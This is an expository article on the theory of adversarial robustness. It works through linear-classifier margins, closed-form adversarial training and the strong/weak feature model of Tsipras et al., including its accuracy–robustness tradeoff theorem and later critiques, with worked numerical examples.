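# Strong and weak features in adversarial robustness: the two-type feature model of Tsipras et al. and its high-dimensional analyses

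## Linear classifiers, small perturbations and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the usual illustration, given by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, an image classifier recognises a photograph of a pig but labels it an airliner after a change too faint for a person to see. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand such changes. Models that are very accurate on ordinary inputs often lack it.

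One explanation concerns features, the individual measurements that make up an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. A few features may correlate strongly with the correct answer while many others correlate with it only weakly. A model that adds up the weak ones can be accurate and still easy to fool. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a small classification task around this idea and proved that no classifier for it can be both very accurate and robust. Much of the later theory concerns linear classifiers, because the worst possible perturbation for them has an exact formula.

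### The classifier and its margin

A binary linear classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and assigns it one of two labels, +1 or −1. It has one weight for each feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the score

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

and the predicted label is the sign of the score. Many versions add a constant to the score. No change to the input can affect that constant, so the formulas below leave it out.

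Let y be the correct label. The margin of a point x is the product y w·x. It is positive exactly when the classifier is right, and its size is the amount by which the score must move before the answer flips. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021), for example, instead uses "margin" for the distance from the nearest training point to the classification boundary, which requires dividing by the length of w. Below, "margin" always means the undivided product.

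### Attack budgets and two kinds of accuracy

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input. With no limit on δ, the attacker could turn the input into a real example of another class, so the theory limits the size of δ to an attack budget ε. Size is usually measured in the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest entry in absolute value, so the attacker can change every feature by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, so the attacker has to divide ε among the features. With many features, the same ε therefore allows much larger perturbations under the ℓ∞ norm, because changing each of d features by ε gives a perturbation of Euclidean length ε√d.

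*Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) gives typical ℓ∞ budgets for images with pixel values between 0 and 1: 0.3 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. These budgets are a conventional stand-in for changes that preserve the content of a picture, though a slight rotation, which also preserves the content, can far exceed them.

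Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test points that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after the worst perturbation within the budget. The attacker can leave a point unchanged, so any point the classifier already gets wrong also counts as wrong under attack, and robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy. The difference between them is the boundary error, which is the share of points that are classified correctly but lie close enough to the boundary for the attacker to push them across. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, write this relation as robust error equals standard error plus boundary error. A classifier with 95% standard accuracy and 60% robust accuracy has a standard error of 5%, a boundary error of 35% and a robust error of 40%.

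### The worst-case margin

After the attack the margin is

y w·(x + δ) = y w·x + y w·δ.

The attacker controls only the last term and wants it as negative as possible. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change each feature independently by up to ε. Moving feature j by the full ε, against the sign of wⱼ for a point with label +1 or along it for label −1, lowers the margin by ε|wⱼ|. Over all features, the margin falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Under an ℓ2 budget, δ has length at most ε, and w·δ changes most when δ lies along the line of w, so the attacker can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖₂.

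Both cases follow one rule. For any norm, the dual norm ‖w‖∗ is the largest value that w·u can take when u has size at most 1. Hence

worst-case margin = y w·x − ε‖w‖∗.

The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The formula also covers structured attacks, in which the attacker can perturb some directions more than others, as long as the dual norm accounts for these differences.

For w = (3, −1, 2) and ε = 0.1, the absolute weights add up to 6, so an ℓ∞ attacker can lower every margin by 0.6. The Euclidean length of w is √14, about 3.74, so an ℓ2 attacker can lower every margin by about 0.37. The point x = (0.2, 0.3, 0.1) with label +1 has a score of 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the classifier is correct. The best ℓ∞ attack, δ = (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), lowers the margin to −0.1 and flips the prediction. The best ℓ2 attack, roughly (−0.080, +0.027, −0.053), leaves a margin of 0.13. The point therefore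 adds to the boundary error under the ℓ∞ budget but not under the ℓ2 budget.

The term ε‖w‖∗ does not depend on x, so every point loses the same amount of margin, and one perturbation is the worst for all points with the same label. Robust accuracy is thus the share of points whose margin exceeds ε‖w‖∗, and for a linear classifier we can compute it without searching for attacks.

### Many small changes in high dimension

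Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the ℓ∞ case to argue that even a linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough features. The attack can change each feature by at most ε. If the weights have average magnitude m, then ‖w‖₁ = md and the attack moves the score by εmd. For fixed ε and m, this shift grows in proportion to the number of features, d.

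Random noise of the same size moves the score far less than the attack does. Suppose that all weights have magnitude m and that each feature moves by +ε or −ε at random. Most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about εm√d. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the attack moves the score by 784εm and the noise by about 28εm. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a logistic regression model (a linear classifier with a smooth loss) that told MNIST 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.25, although people can still read the attacked digits.

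The paper extended the argument to deep neural networks, arguing that they behave almost linearly around a given input. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this the generally accepted explanation at the time. Later evidence has weakened it. Common networks are piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that the attack direction crosses more of the linear regions than a random direction does, the opposite of what would be expected if the networks were nearly linear. The formula is still exact for linear classifiers.

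Even there, high dimension alone does not make a classifier vulnerable, because the unperturbed margin may also grow with d. If each feature adds an average of η to the margin per unit of weight, the margin grows like ηmd and the damage like εmd, so the outcome depends on whether ε is larger than η. A classifier is therefore vulnerable when it relies on features that each contribute very little, and it is not obvious why such a classifier would be accurate.

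### Averaging and the normal distribution

It can be accurate because averaging reduces noise. Suppose d measurements each equal η plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The variances of independent errors add, so their sum has variance d. Dividing the sum by d divides its variance by d², which leaves 1/d. The average of the measurements is therefore normal with mean η and standard deviation 1/√d.

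The accuracy follows from the normal distribution function Φ, where Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. If η is positive, the average of the d measurements has the right (positive) sign with probability Φ(η√d). With η = 0.1, a single measurement has the right sign with probability Φ(0.1), about 54%, and the average of 900 measurements has the right sign with probability Φ(3), about 99.9%.

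Averaging many measurements reduces independent errors because they point in different directions and cancel. It doesn't protect against an attacker who lowers every measurement by ε, because the average also falls by ε, however many measurements there are. The 2018 model of strong and weak features relies on this difference.

### Adversarial training and its closed form

Training a classifier means choosing the weights that minimise a loss over the training points. For a linear classifier the loss is usually a decreasing function g of the margin, such as the logistic loss g(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), so that confident correct answers cost little and wrong ones cost a lot. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the objective:

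minimise over w the average, over training points (x, y), of max g(y w·(x + δ)) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

For a neural network, the inner maximum has no closed-form solution, so practitioners approximate it. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method moves every feature by ε in the direction that locally raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of this kind and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. With either method, training alternates between attacking the current model and updating its weights on the attacked inputs.

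For a linear classifier all this is unnecessary. Since g is decreasing, the largest loss occurs at the smallest margin, and the formula for the smallest margin is already in hand. The inner maximum equals

g(y w·x − ε‖w‖∗).

In the worked example, the logistic loss of the point is 0.47 without an attack, 0.63 under the ℓ2 attack and 0.74 under the ℓ∞ attack. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, prove the identity for any norm and use the fact that, for the usual convex losses, the resulting problem is also convex, so every local minimum is a global one. The identity remains the starting point of current theory. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) uses it for ℓ2 attacks, and Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, use the ℓ∞ version for logistic regression.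 Feng and Paudice also prove that training can be slow despite the closed form. For any ℓ∞ budget and any fixed number of gradient steps of constant size, there is a data set on which the loss stays a fixed distance above its minimum.

The closed form resembles regularisation, in which a penalty on large weights discourages a model from fitting noise in its training data. Ribeiro and colleagues liken the ℓ2 version to ridge regression, which shrinks all weights, and the ℓ∞ version to the Lasso, which sets many weights to zero. But here the norm is inside the loss rather than added to it, so the penalty can disappear once the model classifies its training points with a large enough margin, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out.

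Under ℓ∞ attacks, adversarial training gives zero weight to a feature whose agreement with the label is, on average, smaller than the attack budget ε. Suppose the weight wⱼ is zero or positive and increases by a small amount h. The worst-case margin of a training point changes by h(y xⱼ − ε), because the feature adds h y xⱼ and the attacker subtracts hε. The increase lowers the training loss only if y xⱼ exceeds ε on average over the training points, with low-margin points counting for more. The same holds, with signs reversed, for a negative weight.

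### The view of adversarial training as data augmentation

In 2017 and early 2018, many researchers expected adversarial training to improve standard accuracy as well as robustness. Data augmentation, which adds modified copies of the training examples (such as shifted or mirrored images), was a proven way to improve standard accuracy. A perturbation too small to change the correct label also yields a valid new example, and adversarial training selects the hardest one. In their conference tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter asked whether adversarial training is an "ultimate" version of data augmentation, since it uses the most confusing version of the training set. In their 2018 lecture notes, Mądry and colleagues also call the method "akin to data augmentation" and observe that replacing the maximum in the objective with an average over random transformations gives ordinary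 data augmentation.

Some evidence supported this view. Goodfellow and colleagues had used adversarial training to reduce a network's error on unperturbed MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network had an error of 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.78% with it and a revised stopping rule. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) treated adversarial training as a form of regularisation that improves performance on new data, and built on it to develop a technique that also works with unlabelled examples.

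Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had already reported a contrary result in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. When they applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, standard accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. They suggested, consistent with the prevailing view, that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which helps models that overfit, as those trained on small data sets tend to do, but hurts models that cannot fit even their training data, as was typical on ImageNet. A deeper network lost 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.8, which fits that explanation, though the difference is small. If they were right, the loss of accuracy came from the model's limited capacity and should shrink as models grow.

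## The 2018 model: one strong feature and many weak ones

The task that Tsipras and colleagues devised has d + 1 features. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features depend on it as follows:

- x₁ equals y with probability p and −y with probability 1 − p.
- x₂, …, x_{d+1} are independent normal variables with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

The first feature is strong. The other d features are weak because η is a small positive number of order 1/√d. The example below uses p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, which is 4/√d. With these values, the product of a feature and the label averages 2p − 1 = 0.9 for the strong feature and 0.04 for each weak one.

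### Pooling the weak features

A single weak feature has the same sign as the label with probability Φ(0.04), about 51.6%. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean lies four standard deviations from zero. A classifier that ignores x₁ and predicts the sign of this average is right with probability Φ(4), about 99.997%. The strong feature alone is right 95% of the time, and averaging about 1,700 weak features is enough to match it.

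An ℓ∞ attack with budget ε shifts this average by ε against the label without changing its standard deviation, so the robust accuracy of the averaging classifier is

Φ((η − ε)√d).

At ε = 0.04 the attack exactly cancels the signal, and robust accuracy is 50%. At ε = 0.08 the weak features have mean −0.04y, which is the unperturbed mean for the opposite class, and robust accuracy is Φ(−4), about 0.003%. This attack moves each weak feature by less than a tenth of its standard deviation. The strong feature is always +1 or −1 before the attack, so it keeps its sign under any attack with ε below 1.

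Because η scales as 1/√d, the classification task is equally easy in every dimension. With η = 4/√d, the averaging classifier's accuracy is always Φ(4), but the budget that reverses its predictions, 8/√d, shrinks as d grows, reaching 0.008 with a million weak features. Other constants give the same scaling. Tsipras and colleagues note that η = 3/√d already gives over 99% standard accuracy, and Cagnetta and colleagues restate the model with p = 0.9, η = 10/√d and ε = 20/√d.

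### The Bayes-optimal rule

The averaging classifier ignores the strong feature, so it is not optimal. The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts whichever label is more probable given all the features, which gives it the highest possible standard accuracy on this distribution. The log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two labels' probabilities given the features, shows which label is more probable. Because the labels are equally common and the features are independent given the label, the log-odds is a sum with one term per feature.

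For the strong feature, the value x₁ = +1 has probability p under the label +1 and 1 − p under the label −1. It contributes log(p/(1 − p)), and x₁ = −1 contributes the same amount with a minus sign. For a weak feature, the log-ratio of the two normal densities is

−(xᵢ − η)²/2 + (xᵢ + η)²/2 = 2ηxᵢ.

The total is

log(p/(1 − p))·x₁ + 2η·(x₂ + … + x_{d+1}),

and the optimal prediction is its sign. This is a linear classifier with a large weight on the strong feature and a small, equal weight on each weak one.

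In the example, the strong feature contributes log 19, about 2.9, toward one label or the other. The weak features together contribute 2dη² = 32 on average toward the correct label, with a standard deviation of 8, so the strong feature changes the prediction only in the rare cases where the weak features nearly cancel. Including it lowers the error rate from about 32 to about 13 in a million.

It offers almost no protection against an attack large enough to reverse the weak features. The table gives the accuracy of the example's three classifiers at several attack budgets.

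| Attack budget ε | Average of weak features | Bayes-optimal rule | Strong feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.997% | 99.999% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 97.7% | 98.9% | 95% |
| 0.04 | 50% | 62% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 2.3% | 4.7% | 95% |
| 0.08 | 0.003% | 0.01% | 95% |

More training data would not help, since the Bayes-optimal rule already uses full knowledge of the distribution. A more flexible classifier would not help either, because the paper's impossibility theorem applies to every classifier when ε ≥ 2η.

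### Why standard training finds the weak features

The existence of a fragile classifier does not show that training will produce it. Theorem 2.2 of the paper covers this step for the soft-margin support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that minimises

E[max(0, 1 − y w·x)] + (λ/2)‖w‖₂².

The first term is the expected hinge loss, which falls as the margin grows and reaches zero when the margin is 1. The second is a penalty on large weights. The expectation is over the whole distribution, so there is no sampling error, and Tsipras and colleagues choose λ so that the best weight vector has length 1. If η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, the SVM has standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1% against any attack with ε ≥ 2η.

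The proof first shows that all the weak features get the same weight. Suppose an optimal w gave different weights to two of them. The two features have identical distributions, so swapping their weights gives a second solution with the same loss. The hinge loss is convex, so its expected value at the average of the two solutions is no higher than at the originals. The averaged vector is strictly shorter, so the penalty falls, and the original w cannot have been optimal. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) applies the same kind of symmetry argument to a three-class task and reduces a linear model to two distinct weights.

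With equal weights, the weak features enter the score only through their sum. The proof replaces them with one pooled feature,

z = (x₂ + … + x_{d+1})/√d,

which is normal with mean yη√d and standard deviation 1. In the example the mean is 4y. The score becomes w₁x₁ + vz, where w₁² + v² = 1, and a problem with 10,001 weights has become a problem with two.

The next step is to show that v is at least 1/√2, so that z has at least as much weight as x₁. If v were smaller, w₁ would be larger than 1/√2. On the fraction 1 − p of points where the strong feature is wrong, this large weight would push the score the wrong way, and the average hinge loss on those points would exceed 0.016. The loss over all points would then exceed 0.016(1 − p). A classifier that puts its whole weight on z has an expected loss below 0.0004 and the same length. For p ≤ 0.975, 0.016(1 − p) is at least 0.0004, so the classifier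 that uses only z is better, and a v below 1/√2 cannot be optimal. The bound of 0.975 comes from this comparison. In the example the two sides are 0.0008 and 0.0004. (The Bayes-optimal rule, rescaled to length 1, has weights of about 0.35 on x₁ and 0.94 on z.)

Because v is at least as large as w₁, the classifier is right whenever yz exceeds 1, whatever the value of x₁. Since yz is normal with mean at least 4, this happens with probability at least Φ(3), so the standard accuracy is at least about 99.9%. An attack with ε = 2η lowers the mean of yz to at most −4. The classifier is then wrong whenever yz is below −1, which also has probability at least Φ(3), so the accuracy under attack is at most about 0.1%.

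Tsipras and colleagues chose the SVM for mathematical convenience and write that the proof adapts easily to logistic regression. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, removed the assumption that the weak features are normal, using only their means and variances and their independence given the label. They prove that if there are enough weak features and λ is large enough, the weak features contribute at least as much to the average margin as the weight on x₁. But with p = 0.95 and weak features of variance 1, their sufficient condition requires the mean of the pooled feature z to be nearly 100 standard deviations from zero, even with the best choice of λ, whereas Theorem 2.2 requires only 4.

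### Why adversarial training drops them

Adversarial training applies the hinge loss to the worst-case margin, so the SVM now minimises

E[max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)] + (λ/2)‖w‖₂².

A weak feature with a positive weight wᵢ adds the term wᵢ(ε − y xᵢ) to the quantity inside the maximum. Since y xᵢ has mean η, this term has mean wᵢ(ε − η). When ε exceeds η, the mean is positive because, as in the general argument above, the attacker removes more margin than the feature adds. The feature's randomness cannot offset this, because adding independent zero-mean noise inside a convex function never lowers the function's expected value. Setting wᵢ to zero therefore cannot increase the expected loss, and it strictly reduces the penalty. A negative weight adds a term with an even larger mean, |wᵢ|(ε + η), so the optimal weight on every weak feature is zero.

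The original paper's proof gives the mean as 2η − ε and concludes that, because this is not positive, removing the feature can only lower the loss. The size is wrong, and so is the sign, because a term with a negative mean would tend to lower the loss and would be worth keeping. The theorem's conclusion about the weak features still holds. Balcan and colleagues prove it with the correct bound, |wᵢ|(ε − |μᵢ|), where μᵢ is the average of y xᵢ, again without assuming a normal distribution. The correct calculation also gives a lower threshold, with the weak features raising the loss once ε exceeds η, or 0.04 in the example, whereas the theorem assumes a budget of 2η, or 0.08.

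Only the strong feature is left, and the classifier that outputs its sign has accuracy p with or without an attack. In the example, adversarial training with ε = 0.08 lowers standard accuracy from about 99.999% to 95% and raises robust accuracy from almost zero to 95%. The theorem covers any ε below 1, which is correct for the attack at test time but too wide a range for training. The average of y x₁ is 2p − 1 = 0.9, so by the same calculation an SVM trained with ε ≥ 0.9 would give the strong feature zero weight too.

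Tsipras and colleagues stated the threshold at ε for features in general and checked it on MNIST digits. Cagnetta and colleagues express the same idea in their definitions of useful and robust features. A feature's usefulness is the average of its product with the label, and its robust usefulness is the same average after the worst allowed perturbation. At ε = 0.08, a weak feature in the example has a usefulness of 0.04 and a robust usefulness of −0.04, while the strong feature has 0.9 and 0.82.

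Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found the same threshold without the hinge loss. They considered two normally distributed classes with opposite means and looked for the linear classifier with the lowest robust error under an ℓ∞ attack. When the classes are equally common, this classifier's weights are the feature means after soft-thresholding, which moves each mean towards zero by ε and sets means smaller than ε in absolute value to zero. The result does not apply directly to the 2018 model, whose strong feature is not normally distributed, but Dobriban and colleagues note that the two analyses agree about the weak features.

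Soft-thresholding also suggests that the weak features gradually become less useful as ε grows. In the example, at ε = 0.03, the average of the weak features has a robust accuracy of 84%, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone. A suitable combination of the two reaches about 96%, because the weak features still carry some information that the attacker cannot remove. They become useless to a linear classifier only when ε reaches η.

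This threshold depends only on the means, so it applies only to linear classifiers. Balcan and colleagues point out that a feature can have the same mean in both classes, and so count as non-robust, even though its two distributions differ so much in shape that no allowed perturbation could make them alike. A nonlinear classifier could still use such a feature. A clean threshold can still appear in nonlinear models, however. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), a toy network had to represent many features, 70 of them non-robust by construction. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 at every sparsity level tested, including two levels at which the network kept every feature under standard training.

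### Alternating training may never settle

The proof above minimises the closed-form loss, in which the attack changes with the weights. Balcan and colleagues show that the alternating procedure used for neural networks can behave quite differently, even in the 2018 model.

In the example with ε = 0.08, suppose the first classifier has positive weights on the weak features. The attacker subtracts 0.08y from each, which changes their mean from 0.04y to −0.04y. The weak features still predict the label in the attacked data, but with the opposite sign, so a classifier fitted to these data gives them negative weights. The best attack on that classifier adds 0.08y to the original features, which makes their mean 0.12y, and the next classifier returns to positive weights. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never converge if there are enough weak features and the penalty is large enough.

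In a simulation with p = 0.7, ε = 0.02 and 2,000 features of mean 0.01y and standard deviation 0.01, alternating training reached 100% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Minimising the closed-form loss gave 70% on both, as the theory predicts. The proof assumes that each new classifier fits the attacked data perfectly, which practitioners do not attempt. On MNIST, the two methods had similar robust accuracy when the classifier took a single gradient step between attacks, but alternating training got worse with more steps.

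Training can be treated as a game between the attacker and the classifier, and this game has an equilibrium. In it, the attacker shifts each weak feature by exactly η, which makes the feature's mean zero in both classes. The classifier then gains nothing from giving the weak features weights of either sign. If the attacker shifted them further, the next classifier could learn the reversed signal.

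### Why attacks transfer between classifiers

Adversarial examples built against one classifier often fool another trained separately. This property, called transferability, lets an attacker target a system without access to its weights. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that their model may explain why this happens. Standard training on their distribution gives the weak features positive weights, so an attack that shifts all of these features against the label works on every classifier trained this way.

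With finite training data, how well an attack transfers depends on how closely the weights reflect the distribution. Suppose two people each draw 1,000 training points, ignore x₁, and set the weight of each weak feature to the average of y xᵢ over their own points. In the example, both classifiers have a standard accuracy of about 99.9%, and about 90% of their weights have the correct sign. An attack with ε = 0.08 computed from the first classifier reduces the second's accuracy to about 3%. With only 100 points each, standard accuracy is 93%, and the second classifier keeps an accuracy of about 70% under the transferred attack, although a direct attack would reduce it almost to zero. The attack transfers less well because much of each weight vector is now noise from its own sample, which the other classifier does not share.

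*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) extended the argument to neural networks. If attacks transfer because models share non-robust features, an architecture that learns well from data in which only those features are useful should also be more vulnerable to transferred attacks, and the experiments supported this prediction. But fragility alone does not guarantee that attacks transfer. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) had already derived conditions on the data under which they do, and constructed a task on which they do not transfer between linear and quadratic models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reported poor transfer between networks trained with different objectives, such as supervised and contrastive learning (which trains a network to tell matching pairs of inputs from non-matching ones). It also found that non-robust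 features useful under one objective were not useful under another.

The 2018 explanation predicts that attacks transfer strongly between standardly trained classifiers, because these classifiers share the weak features. Two recent results fit this explanation less well. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that ordinary attacks transferred only weakly between such classifiers and more strongly between adversarially trained ones, even across different architectures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that attacks built on adversarially trained models transfer better, and attributed this to those models' reliance on meaningful parts of the image that many models use. Attacks did transfer strongly between standardly trained models with closely related architectures.

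A small change to the model would account for much of this. The SVM spreads its weight evenly over all the weak features, but a classifier does not need all of them to be accurate. In the example, two classifiers that each averaged a different half of the weak features would both have standard accuracy of about 99.8%, and an attack on the features of one would not affect the other. If real networks pick different subsets of many weak features, and there are few strong features, then adversarially trained networks would have more in common than standard ones. Anything that leads networks to pick the same subset should then increase transfer. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found a strong association between transfer and shared pretraining, which is consistent with this account, though the study did not measure which features the detectors used.

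## The 2018 theorem: high accuracy rules out robustness in this model

The SVM result concerns one way of training a linear classifier, so a neural network or another training method might still do better on the same task. Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues rules this out. If a classifier of any kind has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attack with ε ≥ 2η is at most

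δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

### The proof

Let G₊ be the distribution of the weak features when the label is +1, and G₋ their distribution when it is −1. For a given classifier, let p_ij be the probability that it predicts +1 when the strong feature has sign i and the weak features come from G_j. The four probabilities are p₊₊, p₊₋, p₋₊ and p₋₋.

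When the label is +1, the strong feature is right with probability p, and the classifier's accuracy is p·p₊₊ + (1 − p)·p₋₊. When the label is −1, its accuracy is p(1 − p₋₋) + (1 − p)(1 − p₊₋). Now define

a = 1 − p₊₊ + p₋₋ and b = 1 − p₋₊ + p₊₋.

Half of a is the classifier's error rate on points where the strong feature is right, and half of b is its error rate on points where the strong feature is wrong. Averaging over the two labels gives

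standard accuracy = 1 − ½(pa + (1 − p)b).

The attacker subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature, which turns G₊ into G₋ and G₋ into G₊. A point with label +1 and a correct strong feature now looks exactly like an unperturbed point with label −1 and an incorrect strong feature. The classifier gets the attacked point right only when it would have got the unperturbed one wrong, which happens at the rate b/2. By the same reasoning, its accuracy on attacked points with an incorrect strong feature is a/2. Hence

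accuracy under this attack = ½(pb + (1 − p)a).

Multiply the standard error, ½(pa + (1 − p)b), by p/(1 − p) and compare the result with the accuracy under attack. The coefficient of b is the same in both, and the coefficient of a is at least as large in the scaled error because p ≥ ½. The accuracy under attack is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times the standard error, and so at most pδ/(1 − p), since the standard error is at most δ. Allowing other attacks within the budget can only lower the accuracy further, so the same bound holds for robust accuracy.

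The factor of 19 is the ratio of points where the strong feature is right to points where it is wrong. To resist the attack, a classifier must rely on the strong feature when the weak features contradict it. Doing so causes errors on at most 5% of unperturbed points and gives the correct answer on up to 95% of attacked points.

### The straight-line frontier

The bound is tight at δ = 1 − p, where it equals p, because the classifier that uses only the strong feature has standard and robust accuracy p.

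A classifier can reach the other points on the line by choosing at random between the strong and weak features. Suppose it uses the strong feature with probability q and otherwise predicts the sign of the average of the weak features. If that sign always matches the label when there is no attack, standard accuracy is qp + (1 − q), so δ = q(1 − p). The attack makes the sign wrong every time, so robust accuracy is qp, or δp/(1 − p). As q falls from 1 to 0, the classifier moves along the whole line, from accuracy p on both measures to 100% standard and 0% robust accuracy. The proof covers such random choices because it uses only the probabilities of each prediction.

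In the example with 10,000 weak features, the pooled feature is right 99.997% of the time, so the mixture falls just short of the bound. With q = 0.2, its standard accuracy is 98.997% and its robust accuracy is 19.00%, compared with a bound of 19.05%.

At ε = 2η, a deterministic classifier can reach almost the same point. It predicts the sign of the strong feature unless the pooled feature z has the opposite sign and a size above a threshold t, in which case it predicts the sign of z. Unperturbed, z has mean 4y and standard deviation 1. With t = 3.16, the classifier switches to z 80% of the time when the strong feature is wrong and almost never when it is correct, so standard accuracy is 99%. The attack changes the mean of z to −4y. The classifier then switches to z 80% of the time when the strong feature is correct, which leaves 19% robust accuracy.

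### Attack budgets between η and 2η

An attacker with ε ≥ η can turn every weak feature into pure noise, so no classifier can have robust accuracy above p, the accuracy of the strong feature alone.

But below 2η, a classifier can come close to this ceiling and still have high standard accuracy. The threshold rule with t = 3.16 shows this in the example, where η = 0.04:

| Attack budget ε | Robust accuracy of the threshold rule |
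|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% |
| 0.04 | 94.9% |
| 0.05 | 93.5% |
| 0.06 | 83.3% |
| 0.07 | 53.5% |
| 0.08 | 19.0% |

At ε = 0.05, the attacker can move the mean of z only from 4y to −y, so z is seldom large enough to override the strong feature when the two disagree. The pooled feature becomes more reliable as η√d grows, and for any fixed ratio ε/η below 2, a suitable threshold then brings standard accuracy towards 100% and robust accuracy towards p.

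At ε = 0.05, adversarial training of the SVM drops the weak features instead of finding this compromise, and the resulting classifier has 95% standard and 95% robust accuracy. The threshold rule has 1.5 points less robust accuracy but 4 points more standard accuracy. Part of the standard accuracy lost to adversarial training in this range is therefore due to the training objective, which does not include standard accuracy. When ε is at least 2η, the theorem applies and no objective can avoid the tradeoff between standard and robust accuracy.

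### What the theorem assumes

The theorem holds for every classifier and any amount of data, but the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the chosen distribution. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge implicitly assuming that no classifier for the task is both robust and very accurate. For images, people seem to be a counterexample, since small perturbations rarely change what they see. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even where a perfect classifier exists, current models may owe their accuracy to such features and lose some of it when robust training stops them from using those features.

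The theorem proves that the trade-off is inherent in the 2018 task. Whether it is also inherent in image classification depends on how closely images resemble that task, and several later papers argue that images do not resemble it.

### Classifiers that are too simple

Nakkiran's *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) assumes that robust classifiers exist, as human vision suggests, and proposes that the usual classifiers are too simple to be robust. Its first example has only weak features. Each of n features equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise, so its product with the label averages 0.02. With 40,000 features, the sign of their sum matches y about 99.997% of the time, as in the 2018 example.

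An ℓ∞ attack with ε = ½ can change this sum by 20,000, while the signal averages only 800. Every linear classifier has the same problem. By Nakkiran's argument, a classifier that adds up k of the features has a robust accuracy of at most about 0.89^k. Its standard error is at least 0.49^k, the probability that all k features are wrong. Using more features can therefore make it more accurate but lowers the limit on its robustness. (Nakkiran states the result for ε above 0.01, but the correct threshold is 0.02, the average agreement of a feature with the label.)

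A slightly more complex classifier avoids the trade-off by rounding each feature to the nearer of −1 and +1 before summing the features. Rounding undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so robust accuracy equals standard accuracy.

Rounding works because the original features take only two values, and the attack leaves them at values that never occur naturally. In the 2018 task, an attack of 2η gives the weak features exactly the distribution of the other class, so no preprocessing can detect or undo it. Nakkiran's result is therefore compatible with the theorem, but it shows that a feature weakly correlated with the label is fragile for every classifier only if the two classes also overlap after the attack.

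Nakkiran's second example shows that a robust classifier can be far more complex than an accurate one. The label is a function of n bits that no program can predict much better than chance in less than exponential time. One extra feature reveals the label, but it is so small that the attacker can erase it. A simple classifier can be accurate by using that feature, but a robust classifier can't rely on it and has to compute the function from the n bits.

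### Classes that are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) challenge the trade-off more directly in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, arguing that it is not intrinsic to image classification. They call a distribution r-separated if any two points from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such a distribution, a classifier can assign each input to the class with the nearest possible point. An attack of size r leaves the input within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so this classifier is perfectly accurate and robust up to r.

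They then measured ℓ∞ distances in four image datasets. The closest training images with different labels were 0.212 apart on CIFAR-10, where the usual attack budget is 0.031, and 0.737 apart on MNIST, where they used a budget of 0.1. A ratio of separation to budget of 2 is enough for the argument. The smallest ratio was about 3, on the house-number dataset SVHN, after they set aside three duplicate or noisy examples.

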